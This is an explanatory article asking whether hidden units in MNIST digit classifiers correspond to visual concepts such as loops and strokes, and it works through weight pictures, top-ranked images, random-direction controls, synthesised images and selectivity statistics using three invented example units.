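# Do the hidden units of digit classifiers match visual concepts that people recognise?

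## Digit networks, hidden units and what a match with a visual concept would mean

A digit classifier is a program that takes an image of one handwritten digit and outputs a label from 0 to 9. A neural network computes this label in stages. The pixels determine a set of intermediate numbers, those determine another set, and the last set determines the label. Each intermediate number is the output of a hidden unit. The designer chooses how many hidden units there are, and training determines what each one responds to. The training data label each image with its digit but don't label strokes or loops. Introductory lessons still suggest that the units might come to represent such parts, with one unit for a loop and another for a vertical line. Researchers have tested this idea in several ways, but their results are easy to misread without a clear definition of a match between a unit and a shape.

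### One image through one network

Most of the tests use MNIST, a database from the early 1990s of digits written by American census employees and high-school students. It holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each split roughly evenly among the ten digits. Each image is a greyscale grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The makers of the database scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it in the grid by its centre of mass. As a result, the top of a 9 falls on roughly the same pixels in most images of a 9.

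3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a mathematics education site, introduces a network small enough to follow by hand. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units each, and ten outputs. Take an image of a 9. Its 784 pixels become 784 numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_{784}$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Every unit in the first hidden layer has its own 784 weights, one per pixel, and one further number, its bias $b$. The unit's activation on the image is

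$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_{784}x_{784} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the bias is −10 and the weighted sum for this 9 is 12. The total is then 2, and the activation is about 0.88. An image with a weighted sum of 7 gives a total of −3 and an activation of about 0.05. People say that the unit "fires" on the first image and not on the second, which assumes a threshold between the two activations that the researcher has to choose.

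The second hidden layer takes the first layer's 16 activations as inputs, just as the first takes the pixels, and the ten outputs are computed in the same way from the second layer's 16 activations. The network predicts the digit with the largest output. The first hidden layer has 12,560 weights and biases, the second 272 and the output layer 170, so training adjusts 13,002 numbers in all. Newer networks mostly replace the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activations then have no upper limit, and an activation of 3 need not mean the same thing in different units.

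A first-layer unit with the right weights would detect edges. 3Blue1Brown builds such a unit by giving positive weights to a short row of pixels and negative weights to the pixels just above and below it. The weighted sum is then greatest when the row is bright and its surroundings are dark. Without the negative weights, a big bright blob would excite the unit just as well. The detector works in only one place because, according to the University of Washington's *neural networks* course notes, units in a plain network of this kind connect to specific inputs. A convolutional network avoids this problem by applying one small set of weights at every position in the image.

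### Units, directions, features and concepts

A unit gives one number per image. A weighted combination of the units in a layer also gives one number, for instance 0.6 times the third activation plus 0.8 times the eleventh, and the weights define a direction. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) writes this number as $\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations on image $x$ and $v$ is the list of weights. A single unit is the special case in which $v$ has one non-zero entry. Some combination of units may track whether an image contains a loop even though no single unit does, and someone who inspects the 16 units one at a time would miss that combination.

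A feature is whatever input pattern a unit or direction responds to, whether or not people have a word for it. Some units respond to several patterns that a person would call unrelated. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call these units polysemantic. Their example is a unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on photographs, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

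A visual concept is a pattern that people recognise and can label, such as a loop or a slant. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) let a user define a concept with two sets of images, positive examples that contain it and negative examples that lack it. By that definition, a unit matches "loop" to the extent that its activation separates the two sets, so the degree of match depends on who sorted the images and how.

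### The expectation of edges and loops

People recognise a 9 as a loop on top of a line. 3Blue1Brown uses this to motivate the network's layers. Ideally, each unit in the second hidden layer would correspond to one such component, so that any generally loopy pattern near the top of the image would bring a particular unit close to 1. The first hidden layer would detect the short edges that make up loops and long lines, and the output layer would only have to learn which components make up which digit. 3Blue1Brown presents this as a hope, and the same network does not fulfil it after training, when its first-layer weights look almost random.

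The hope has some support from Olah and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that they had found curve-detecting units in every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined. They traced how InceptionV1 builds curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors, then feeds them into detectors for circles and spirals. They also said that researchers disagreed about whether such meaningful units were typical. Their evidence comes from convolutional networks and does not necessarily apply to fully connected ones, such as the 16-and-16 network, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) describes convolutional networks as at least somewhat interpretable, citing their edge and wheel detectors, but reports that fully connected networks "do not appear to be interpretable".

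Reading digits well doesn't require detecting loops and lines either. The same 2025 paper trained networks with no hidden units, in which the 784 pixels feed straight into ten outputs, and they classified about 92.5% of the test images correctly. Kališnik (2016), in *Tropical Coordinates on the Space of Persistence Barcodes*, gave a classifier only measurements of connected pieces and loops, taken while sweeping across the image from each of its four sides, and it reached 92.41% on 10,000 digits. The two experiments used different amounts of data and different classifiers, so the near-tie is a coincidence. Still, a classifier can evidently score about 92% whether or not it uses intermediate parts such as loops. The 16-and-16 network does better, at about 96% according to 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, but its hidden units could have produced that improvement in many ways. *Understanding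 the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) makes the general point that classification accuracy does not reveal how a network solves its task, so one has to examine the units to find out.

### Three claims about a unit

The claim "Unit 7 is a loop detector" can mean at least three things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Saying that a hidden unit matches a visual concept can mean that the unit responds to one coherent pattern. The images that activate it then share that visible pattern, and images without the pattern don't activate it. Both conditions need checking. A unit that fires on every loop and also on every thick diagonal stroke would seem to meet the first condition if someone examined only the loops.

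Saying that a hidden unit matches a visual concept can mean that it responds to one digit class, for example by firing on 9s and rarely on anything else. This is by far the easiest claim to test, because MNIST has labels for classes but not for strokes. This partly explains why so many statistics about hidden units are about classes.

A claimed match can also mean that the network's predictions depend on the unit. A unit in the last hidden layer affects the outputs through ten weights, one for each digit. If those weights were equal, the unit would raise or lower all ten totals by the same amount and could never change which output is largest, even if it tracked loops accurately. More realistically, predictions might not depend on a unit because other units duplicate its information. Testing dependence means changing activations and watching the prediction. *Explaining Neural Networks with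 Reasons* (2025) does this with LeNet, an early convolutional design, trained on MNIST to more than 99% accuracy. For a given digit, the experiment selects the 20 units in a hidden layer that count most strongly against that digit, changes their activations on images of it, and counts a success when the prediction flips to another digit. A success shows that the prediction depends on those 20 units together, but not whether any of them responds to something a person would recognise.

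In arguing that some units are curve detectors, Olah and colleagues test what the units detect with photographs, synthetic curves and rotated images, and they treat the units' role in later layers as a separate argument. They also complain that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The same problem arises with digits, where a unit that seems to detect 9s may instead detect a patch of ink that 9s usually have and other digits usually don't.

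### Which digits contain which shapes

Digits suit this question because their shapes are few, have ordinary names, and recur across classes. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) gives an example from a network trained so that a small set of learned concepts explains its labels. Among the five most frequently active concepts, 0 and 9 shared three and differed in one, located at the lower end of the 9's vertical stroke.

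The closed loop is the easiest shape to define exactly. Topologists write the number of holes in a figure as $\beta_1$. *PFlow-T* (2026), a paper on image generation, counts no holes in the digit 1, one in 0 and two in 8. Kališnik gives counts for all ten digits, allowing for variation in handwriting, and *The Ring of Algebraic Functions on Persistence Bar Codes* (2013) has the same counts. The table lists her counts beside the labels that Crabbé and van der Schaar assigned to whole classes for their experiments.

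| Digit | Closed loops as people write it (Kališnik) | Class label: loop (Crabbé and van der Schaar) | Class label: vertical line | Class label: curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | none | no | yes | no |
| 2 | depends on style | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | depends on style | no | no | yes |
| 4 | depends on style | no | yes | no |
| 5 | none | no | no | yes |
| 6 | one | yes | no | yes |
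| 7 | none | no | yes | no |
| 8 | two | yes | no | yes |
| 9 | one | yes | no | yes |

The two loop columns differ for the 2, the 3 and the 4. A label for the whole class counts every 2 as having a loop, including those written with a plain angle at the bottom, and no 3 or 4 as having one, including 3s with a closed curl and 4s with a closed top. A unit that detected closed loops perfectly would therefore be scored as wrong on some images of all three digits. The label can also be wrong for an 8, since Kališnik found some 8s without any closed loop among the images her classifier got wrong.

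There is even less agreement about lines. The class labels mark the 9 as having no vertical line, while *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) interprets one of its learned concepts as a vertical line and finds it true for 4, 5, 7 and 9. *MNIST-PRO* (2026), a test for AI agents that see only part of a digit at a time, sorts digits into strokes (1, 4, 7), curves (2, 3, 5) and closed loops (0, 6, 8, 9), so the stem of the 9 is not recorded. These schemes reflect different decisions about what to call a vertical line, and none of them is wrong, but a unit can match one and fail to match another.

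No shape in the table belongs to a single digit under any of the schemes. A detector that fired on every 0, 6, 8 and 9 and nothing else would draw only about a quarter of its images from any one class, and a true loop detector would draw even less because it must also fire on looped 2s, 3s and 4s. Shape alone can't distinguish all ten digits, because the three class labels in the table sort them into only three groups (0, 2, 6, 8 and 9; 1, 4 and 7; 3 and 5), and a 6 differs from a 9 mainly in where the loop sits. Adding position narrows the set of digits a unit responds to but still leaves several. A unit for loops in the upper half should fire on 8s, 9s and closed 4s, and a unit for loops in the lower half should fire on 6s, 8s and many 2s. A unit that fires only on 9s is therefore not a loop detector, even though every image that activates it contains a loop.

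It need not detect any other nameable part either. It could respond to something found only in 9s, such as a loop joined to a stem at a certain height, or it could compare the image pixel by pixel with a blurred average of all 9s. In the 2025 harmonic-loss paper, for example, one of the two methods used to train networks without hidden units produced ten sets of weights that each resemble a picture of a whole digit. An output with such weights separates its class from the others fairly well without detecting a loop or stem.

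## Looking at weights and at the images that excite a unit most

The 784 weights and the bias of a unit in the first hidden layer describe everything it computes. Looking at them can show whether a unit that fires only on 9s detects part of the digit or compares the image with a whole 9.

### Weights as a picture

Each weight can be drawn at the position of its pixel on the 28-by-28 grid. 3Blue1Brown colours positive weights blue and negative weights red, and makes larger weights brighter. A detector for a short horizontal edge would look like a blue bar with red above and below it.

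The trained 16-and-16 network from 3Blue1Brown's lessons, which began in October 2017, had no such bars. Its first-layer weights looked almost random, with only loose patterns and odd blobs.

Some of that random look may be left over from before training. MNIST digits sit near the middle of the grid, so some border pixels are dark in every training image. Training corrects a weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel, so a weight on an always-dark pixel keeps its random starting value, unless the training method also shrinks all weights. This can't explain the random look at the centre of the picture, where digits do have ink. 3Blue1Brown also fed the network an image of random noise, and the network confidently classified it as a 5. An image with no strokes can therefore produce hidden activations that lead to a 5.

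Weight pictures are easier to follow in a pruned network, where most connections have been removed. One digit network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units classified 90.5% of test images correctly with 2% of its weights. A version with an intact first layer and heavily pruned later layers reached 93.5%. Some of its weight pictures show recognisable shapes, while others look like scattered pixels. Several units help rule out a digit. For example, ink in the middle of the image, where a 0 is empty, excites a unit that counts against 0. The output for 2 is a constant in this network, so the prediction is 2 whenever the other nine outputs are below that constant.

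In these sparse networks, ink near the bottom edge counts against a 1 and so helps to separate 1s from 7s. A person would be unlikely to describe the difference that way. The networks probably use this cue because MNIST centres each digit by its centre of mass. A 7 has most of its ink at the top, so centring pushes its lower end closer to the bottom edge than that of a 1, whose ink is spread evenly. A unit that uses this cue responds to a side effect of the preprocessing, and its weights can be clear without matching any stroke.

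A weight picture doesn't show how often each pattern of ink occurs. The largest weights might lie in a corner that digits rarely reach, so that smaller weights near the centre determine when the unit fires. The method also works only for the first hidden layer, because the weights of later units don't connect to pixels. To picture a second-layer unit, researchers sometimes blend the first-layer pictures in proportion to that unit's weights. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, warn that the blend ignores the nonlinear function between the layers, and that keeping only the few largest weights can give a misleading picture.

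### Ranking test images by activation

Ranking images works for a unit in any layer. Run the network on images that it did not see in training, usually the 10,000 test images, and record the unit's activation on each. Then sort the images by activation and look at the top ten or so for something they share. In symbols, the best image in a set $\mathcal{I}$ for unit $i$ is

$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle,$$

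where $\phi(x)$ is again the list of the layer's activations and $e_i$ is the direction that picks out unit $i$ alone.

Erhan and colleagues point out that there is no rule for how many images to keep or how to combine them, and that only part of each image may cause the high activation. Ten images are only a thousandth of the test set. They leave out all the images that excite the unit moderately, and all those that contain the shape it supposedly detects but don't activate it. Class purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to their most common class, measures one aspect of such a set but not the strokes in the images.

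*Intriguing properties of neural networks* applied the ranking to MNIST in 2013. It ranked the test images along single units and, as a control, along random directions, replacing $e_i$ in the formula with a vector $v$ of random weights. If training had given individual units a special role, their top images should have more in common than those of a random mixture of units. The table gives the digits and captions for seven of the eight rows of images. The remaining row is for a random direction and has the caption "round top stroke".

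| Ranked along | Digits among the top images | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| a unit | 0s, 5s and 6s (0505566505) | lower round stroke |
| a unit | 2s and a 3 | upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke |
| a unit | 5s, 6s and 9s | left, upper round stroke |
| a unit | 2s and 6s | diagonal straight stroke |
| a random direction | 5s and a 0 | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| a random direction | 2s only | lower left loop |
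| a random direction | 2s and 3s | right, upper round stroke |

The captions for the random directions are about as convincing as those for the units. The paper concludes that the units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, and it reports the same for AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on photographs. Because a random direction can also yield ten similar images, such similarity isn't evidence that training produced a detector for whatever the images share, although people often infer this.

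The captions are weak evidence even about the units they describe. The row 0505566505 mixes three classes, so its unit is not a detector for one digit. 0s, 5s and 6s all curve at the bottom, but so do 3s and 8s, which don't appear in the row. Either the unit responds to something narrower than a lower round stroke, or ten images are too few to include them. The row of 2s fits "lower left loop", but it would fit anything else that 2s have in common equally well. Two of the captions contain an "or", which leaves open whether both strokes matter or the images don't show which one does.

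The comparison is based on eight rows. The paper doesn't report how many rows were examined, and no independent raters judged them. It is unclear which network produced the digits. The paper describes the experiment's network as a convolutional network trained on MNIST, but its list of MNIST architectures has only a fully connected network and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input). The experiment is a good reason to include random directions in any such inspection, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how units compare with them.

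### The same control with counts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the control quantitatively, on text instead of images. BERT is a language model whose final layer gives 768 numbers for each sentence. They took the ten sentences in one of four text collections that had the highest values for one of these numbers, or along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space. Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern without knowing whether the ten sentences were top-ranked or drawn at random.

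| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Top-ranked sentences clearly have more in common than random ones, but single coordinates did no better than random directions. With so few sets, a real gap of about 20 percentage points either way could have gone unnoticed.

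The patterns also depended on which collection the sentences came from. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia passages were about dated historical events. Each list seems to reveal a clear concept, and someone who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. Digit studies usually rank images only from MNIST, so they can't detect this kind of change.

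Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and they resemble each other whether or not the direction represents anything. The same probably happens with digits. In a late layer of an accurate classifier, images of the same class lie close together, so the farthest images along almost any direction will come from one or two classes. Many random directions should therefore produce a row of 2s. A fair baseline for such a row would be ten 2s drawn at random from the test set, since they would also share many strokes.

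*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about a network trained on photographs, reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do. It cites similar results from another group. The digit rows don't contradict this, because there are too few of them to reveal a difference in rates. Random baselines are also useful for newer methods. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders with nearly random directions that score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

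### Synthesising an image

A test set contains only the digits that people happened to write. Erhan and colleagues therefore searched for the best image of any kind, including ones that nobody wrote:

$$x^* = \underset{x:\ \|x\| = \rho}{\arg\max}\ h_{ij}(\theta, x).$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the total that unit $i$ of layer $j$ computes before the sigmoid, and $\theta$ is the network's fixed weights and biases. The norm $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. It is fixed at $\rho$ because otherwise one could often increase the total without limit by making the image brighter.

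The search, called activation maximisation, starts from an image of random pixels. A computer calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the unit's total, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the total, and rescales the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset. It repeats these steps until the total hardly rises.

For a first-layer unit with weights $w$, the image that excites the unit most can be found without a search. If the norm of $x$ is at most $\rho$, the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is at most $\|w\|\rho$, and it reaches that value only when $x$ is a positive multiple of $w$. The synthesised image is the weight picture, so activation maximisation extends weight pictures to the later layers.

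Erhan and colleagues tested the method on units from the second and third hidden layers of networks trained on 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits. They started the search from nine random images per unit, and most of the nine ended at roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units, and found that it mostly excited the unit it came from. The third-layer patterns looked interpretable to them and often resembled parts of digits. This is more encouraging than the blobs in the 16-and-16 network, but these were different networks, which had learned from unlabelled images and had not yet been trained to classify digits. The patterns also contain pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, because restricting the values gave worse results, so no handwritten digit could look exactly like them.

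*Feature Visualization* argues that synthesising images can separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. In a set of real digits, a loop at the top nearly always comes with other ink, and ranking the images by activation doesn't show which of the two matters. Ideally, a synthesised image contains only what raises the activation, but an unrestricted search on a deep network tends to produce high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly and resembles no real image.

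Such patterns are a problem on MNIST too. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units that misclassified only 1.64% of test images. Carefully chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. A network can therefore respond very differently to real digits and to images just outside that set, where an unconstrained search for the image that excites a unit most can easily end.

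To get recognisable pictures, researchers restrict the search. They may penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or require the image to keep its effect when shifted or rotated slightly. They may also search only among images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can generate. This last method gives the most realistic results, but, as *Feature Visualization* notes, it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the unit and which from the second network. For example, a digit generator could add a closed loop because most of its training 9s had one, even if the unit does not respond to loops.

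Critics of synthesised images also object to how researchers choose the restrictions. Researchers usually keep adjusting the penalties and other settings until the pictures seem meaningful, rather than fixing a procedure in advance. If someone tunes a method until its output looks like a stroke, the resemblance is poor evidence about the unit. Even a picture made without such tuning can be incomplete, since the search usually ends at one image. If a unit responds to both loops and diagonal lines, the image might show only a loop.

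Defenders can reply that a synthesised picture only has to suggest a hypothesis, which real images can then test. In *Feature Visualization*, one synthesised image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture instead. Real images broadly supported the fur hypothesis, and one that excited the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The reply seems right, but the support then comes from the real images, and any interpretation of a synthesised picture remains a guess until someone checks it against them. Even then, a check by one researcher doesn't establish whether other people would see the same thing, which takes experiments with raters.

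### Narrow and wide layers

How readable the images are may depend on how many units the layer has. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained two convolutional networks on MNIST, one with 20 units in the last hidden layer and the other with 2,048. They then synthesised images for randomly chosen units in each of these layers. The images from the 20-unit layer resembled digits more closely, while those from the 2,048-unit layer were not interpretable, even though both networks reached 99.0% test accuracy.

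They found the opposite for whole layers. They recorded a layer's activations on many images and used a standard method to place the activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations within each square and synthesised an image to match each average. The wide network's map had separate areas for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar, while the narrow network's map had none of these.

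Closed tops, loops and crossbars are visual concepts that people recognise. The wide layer evidently contained information about them, but it was spread over many units, so inspecting the 2,048 units one at a time would have missed it. The readable units of the narrow network instead produced images that resembled digits, which suggests that they match classes more than strokes. No raters judged either set of pictures. Gilboa and Gur-Ari also needed synthesis for the maps, so the objections to synthesised images apply to the maps too. Those objections apply less to the separate areas for looped and plain 2s, because the grouping was visible in the activations before any image was synthesised.

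### Averaging every image that activates a unit

A researcher can also average all the images that activate a unit, instead of picking ten or synthesising one. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (September 2026) did this in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* for an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU units. They count a unit as active when its weighted sum plus its bias is at least zero, the threshold above which a ReLU's output is positive. Each image's neural code is a list of ones and zeros recording which units are active. For each unit, they average the training images that activate it and subtract the average of those that don't. The resulting map shows which pixels tend to have more ink when the unit is active and which tend to have more when it is inactive.

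The map averages over the whole training set, so a few unusual images can't dominate it. But if a unit responds to loops at the top and also to diagonal strokes, the average blurs the two and may look like neither. The map can also include parts of a digit that the unit doesn't respond to. A unit that is active on most 0s will have a ring in its map even if it responds to only one side of the ring.

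Yerrapati and colleagues then examined the weights from the hidden units to the ten outputs and found no digit that depended on a single unit. The table shows the units they highlight for five of the digits.

| Digit | Units with positive weights | Units with negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2, 3 |

Unit 3 supports both 3 and 6 and counts against 9, while unit 5 counts against 0, 1 and 6. We would expect digits to share units if the units detected strokes, because strokes recur across digits. But we would also expect this if the units responded to arbitrary mixtures of pixels, so we can't tell from the table which is true. The negative weights resemble the way the pruned networks rule out digits, and those for 6 are among the strongest weights in the layer.

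A unit's effect on an output for a given image is its weight multiplied by its activation, so a unit with a large weight matters little if it is rarely active. Yerrapati and colleagues reported no accuracy figure for the network and did not switch any units off, so it is unknown how much each digit's prediction depends on the listed units.

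## Selectivity and class diversity statistics, worked through for ten digits

Yerrapati and colleagues linked hidden units to digits through the units' outgoing weights. Researchers can also link them through activations, by running the network on labelled test images, recording each unit's activation on every image, and averaging the activations separately for each digit. A layer of 16 units gives a table with 16 rows and ten columns. Several statistics reduce a row, or the activations behind it, to a single number for how selectively the unit responds to one digit.

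These statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit. We can see why with three invented units and a test set of 100 images of each digit. Unit A outputs 1 for every image of a 0, 6, 8 or 9 and 0 for every other image, like an idealised loop detector. Unit B outputs 1 for five of the 7s and 0 for the other 995 images. Unit C outputs 0.6 for every 7 and 0.2 for every other image.

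| Mean activation on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

### Comparing class means

The class selectivity index needs only this table. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from measures that neuroscientists use for brain cells:

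$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest of the ten class means and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over the other nine classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean on every digit, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one digit. A unit that never fires would give 0 divided by 0, so *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to make the score 0.

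For Unit A, $\mu_{\max}$ is 1 and $\mu_{-\max}$ is 3/9, so the index is 0.5. For Unit B, the two means are 0.05 and 0, so the index is 1. For Unit C, they are 0.6 and 0.2, so the index is 0.5. Units A and C get the same score, although A splits the digits into a group of four and a group of six while C separates the 7s from the other digits.

The index also doesn't depend on how activations vary within a class. A unit that gave 1 on sixty of the 7s and on twenty images of each of the other digits, and 0 otherwise, would have the same class means as Unit C, and so the same index of 0.5. But C separates the 7s perfectly, while this unit would miss forty of them and fire on 180 images of other digits.

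Adding a constant to every activation changes the index without changing which images excite the unit most. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained...*, show this with generated data that also has ten classes of 100 items. One of their artificial units is highly active on every class and 0.1 higher on one of them. The items that activate it most all belong to that class, yet its index, which they call class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), is only 0.06.

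A unit with a low index can still be informative about the digit. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. In an extreme case, a unit's activation is exactly 0 on every 0, 0.1 on every 1, and so on up to 0.9 on every 9. The digit could be identified from that activation alone, but the unit's index is only 0.38.

### Purity and class entropy

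Other statistics ignore the class means and count which images activate the unit. Suppose $n$ images do so, and $n_c$ of them belong to class $c$. Then

$$\text{purity} = \max_c \frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad H = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} \log_2 \frac{n_c}{n}.$$

The second quantity, the entropy of the class distribution, is the usual measure of class diversity. It is 0 bits when all the activating images show the same digit and has a maximum of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits when they are spread evenly over all ten. Unit A fires on 400 images, 100 from each of four digits, so its purity is 0.25 and its entropy is 2 bits. Unit B has purity 1 and entropy 0. Unit C's activation is above zero on all 1,000 images, so it has the lowest possible purity, 0.1, and the highest possible entropy.

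Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, use this purity and also a version that weights each image by its activation. Weighting raises Unit C's purity to 0.25, the same as Unit A's, because the 7s contribute 60 of its total activation of 240. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) also weights the entropy by activation, over the images that activate a unit most. It reports the standard deviation of the label numbers too, as a rough sign of how broad a category the unit covers. The standard deviation is useful only if neighbouring numbers stand for similar things. It would be meaningless for digits, since 0 and 9 both have a loop but are as far apart as two labels can be.

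Many researchers count only the images with the highest activations, usually the top 60. That number comes from a 2015 experiment by Zhou and colleagues on networks trained on photographs. Raters named what the critical parts of the 60 images had in common. If 50 of the images showed a lamp, for example, the unit scored 50/60, or 0.83. Gale and colleagues approximate this score by replacing the raters' judgements with class labels. This saves a lot of work, but the score no longer depends on whether anyone recognises a shared pattern.

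Unit C has purity 1 over its top 60 images, all of which are 7s. The other two units have no clear top 60 because of ties. Unit A gives the same activation to 400 images. Choosing 60 of these at random gives a purity of about 0.3, but if the test set is sorted by digit, a program that keeps tied images in file order could choose 60 images of the digit 0, giving a purity of 1. Unit B has only five active images, and filling the other 55 places at random from images with zero activation lowers its purity to about 0.2. Real activations are rarely tied above zero, but ReLU units often output exactly 0 for many images, so a rarely active unit can easily have fewer than 60 active images.

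### Information about the label

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the digit. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, compute it for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. They first sort each activation into one of a few bins. With two bins, the binned activation $T$ is 1 if the activation is above a cut and 0 if it isn't. With $Y$ for the digit label,

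$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T).$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the unit's output, which is large when the unit fires on about half the images. It is unrelated to class diversity, though both are called "entropy". $H(T \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the digit is known.

The second form of the equation shows how mutual information differs from class entropy. Without the unit, the uncertainty about the digit is 3.32 bits. If Unit A fires, four digits remain possible, leaving 2 bits of uncertainty. If it doesn't fire, six digits remain, leaving $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. The weighted average is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 2.58 \approx 2.35$ bits, so the unit provides about 0.97 bits of information about the digit. Class entropy covers only the images on which the unit fires, while mutual information also covers those on which it stays off, which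 make up most of the test set for a rarely active unit. Every image on which Unit B fires is a 7, but it fires on only 0.5% of images, so it provides only about 0.017 bits.

With two bins, a unit's mutual information is at most 1 bit, and a unit comes close to that limit by dividing the digits into two groups of similar size. Unit A therefore scores much higher than a perfect detector of one digit could. Unit C, cut at 0.4, detects the 7 perfectly, but its mutual information is only 0.47 bits.

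Amjad and colleagues propose another measure for units that distinguish one class, Kullback-Leibler selectivity:

$$\max_y D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{T \mid Y=y} \,\|\, P_T\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log_2 \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

For each digit $y$, the divergence measures how much the unit's firing rate on that digit differs from its rate on all images. Kullback-Leibler selectivity is the largest of these ten divergences. Unit A fires on 100% of 0s and on 40% of all images, which gives $\log_2(1/0.4) \approx 1.32$ bits. Unit C, with its cutoff at 0.4, gives $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.32$ bits for the 7. Mutual information is the average of the same ten divergences, weighted by how common each digit is, so it cannot exceed Kullback-Leibler selectivity.

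### Separating one digit from the rest

A unit that detects a digit should fire on most images of that digit and on few others. Localist selectivity is the strictest version of this requirement. Following work by Bowers and colleagues, Gale and colleagues call a unit localist for a class if every image of that class activates it more than any image of another class does. Unit C is localist for the 7, while units A and B aren't localist for any digit.

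A single 7 with an unusually low activation would disqualify a unit, so Gale and colleagues also use a graded version, recall with perfect precision. It is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than every image of the other classes. Unit C scores 1, Unit B 0.05 and Unit A 0.

Informedness allows some errors of both kinds. For a given class and threshold,

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} - \text{false alarm rate},$$

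where recall is the share of the class's images on which the unit fires and the false alarm rate is the share of all other images on which it fires. One normally reports the highest value over all classes and thresholds. Unit A fires on every 0 and on 300 of the 900 other images, so its best informedness is 0.67. Unit B never fires wrongly but misses 95 of the 7s, for a score of 0.05. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6 gives Unit C a perfect 1.

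| Statistic | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Purity, all activating images | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Purity, top 60 (ties broken at random) | about 0.3 | about 0.2 | 1 |
| Class entropy, all activating images | 2 bits | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Mutual information, cut at 0 | 0.97 bits | 0.017 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information, cut at 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0.017 bits | 0.47 bits |
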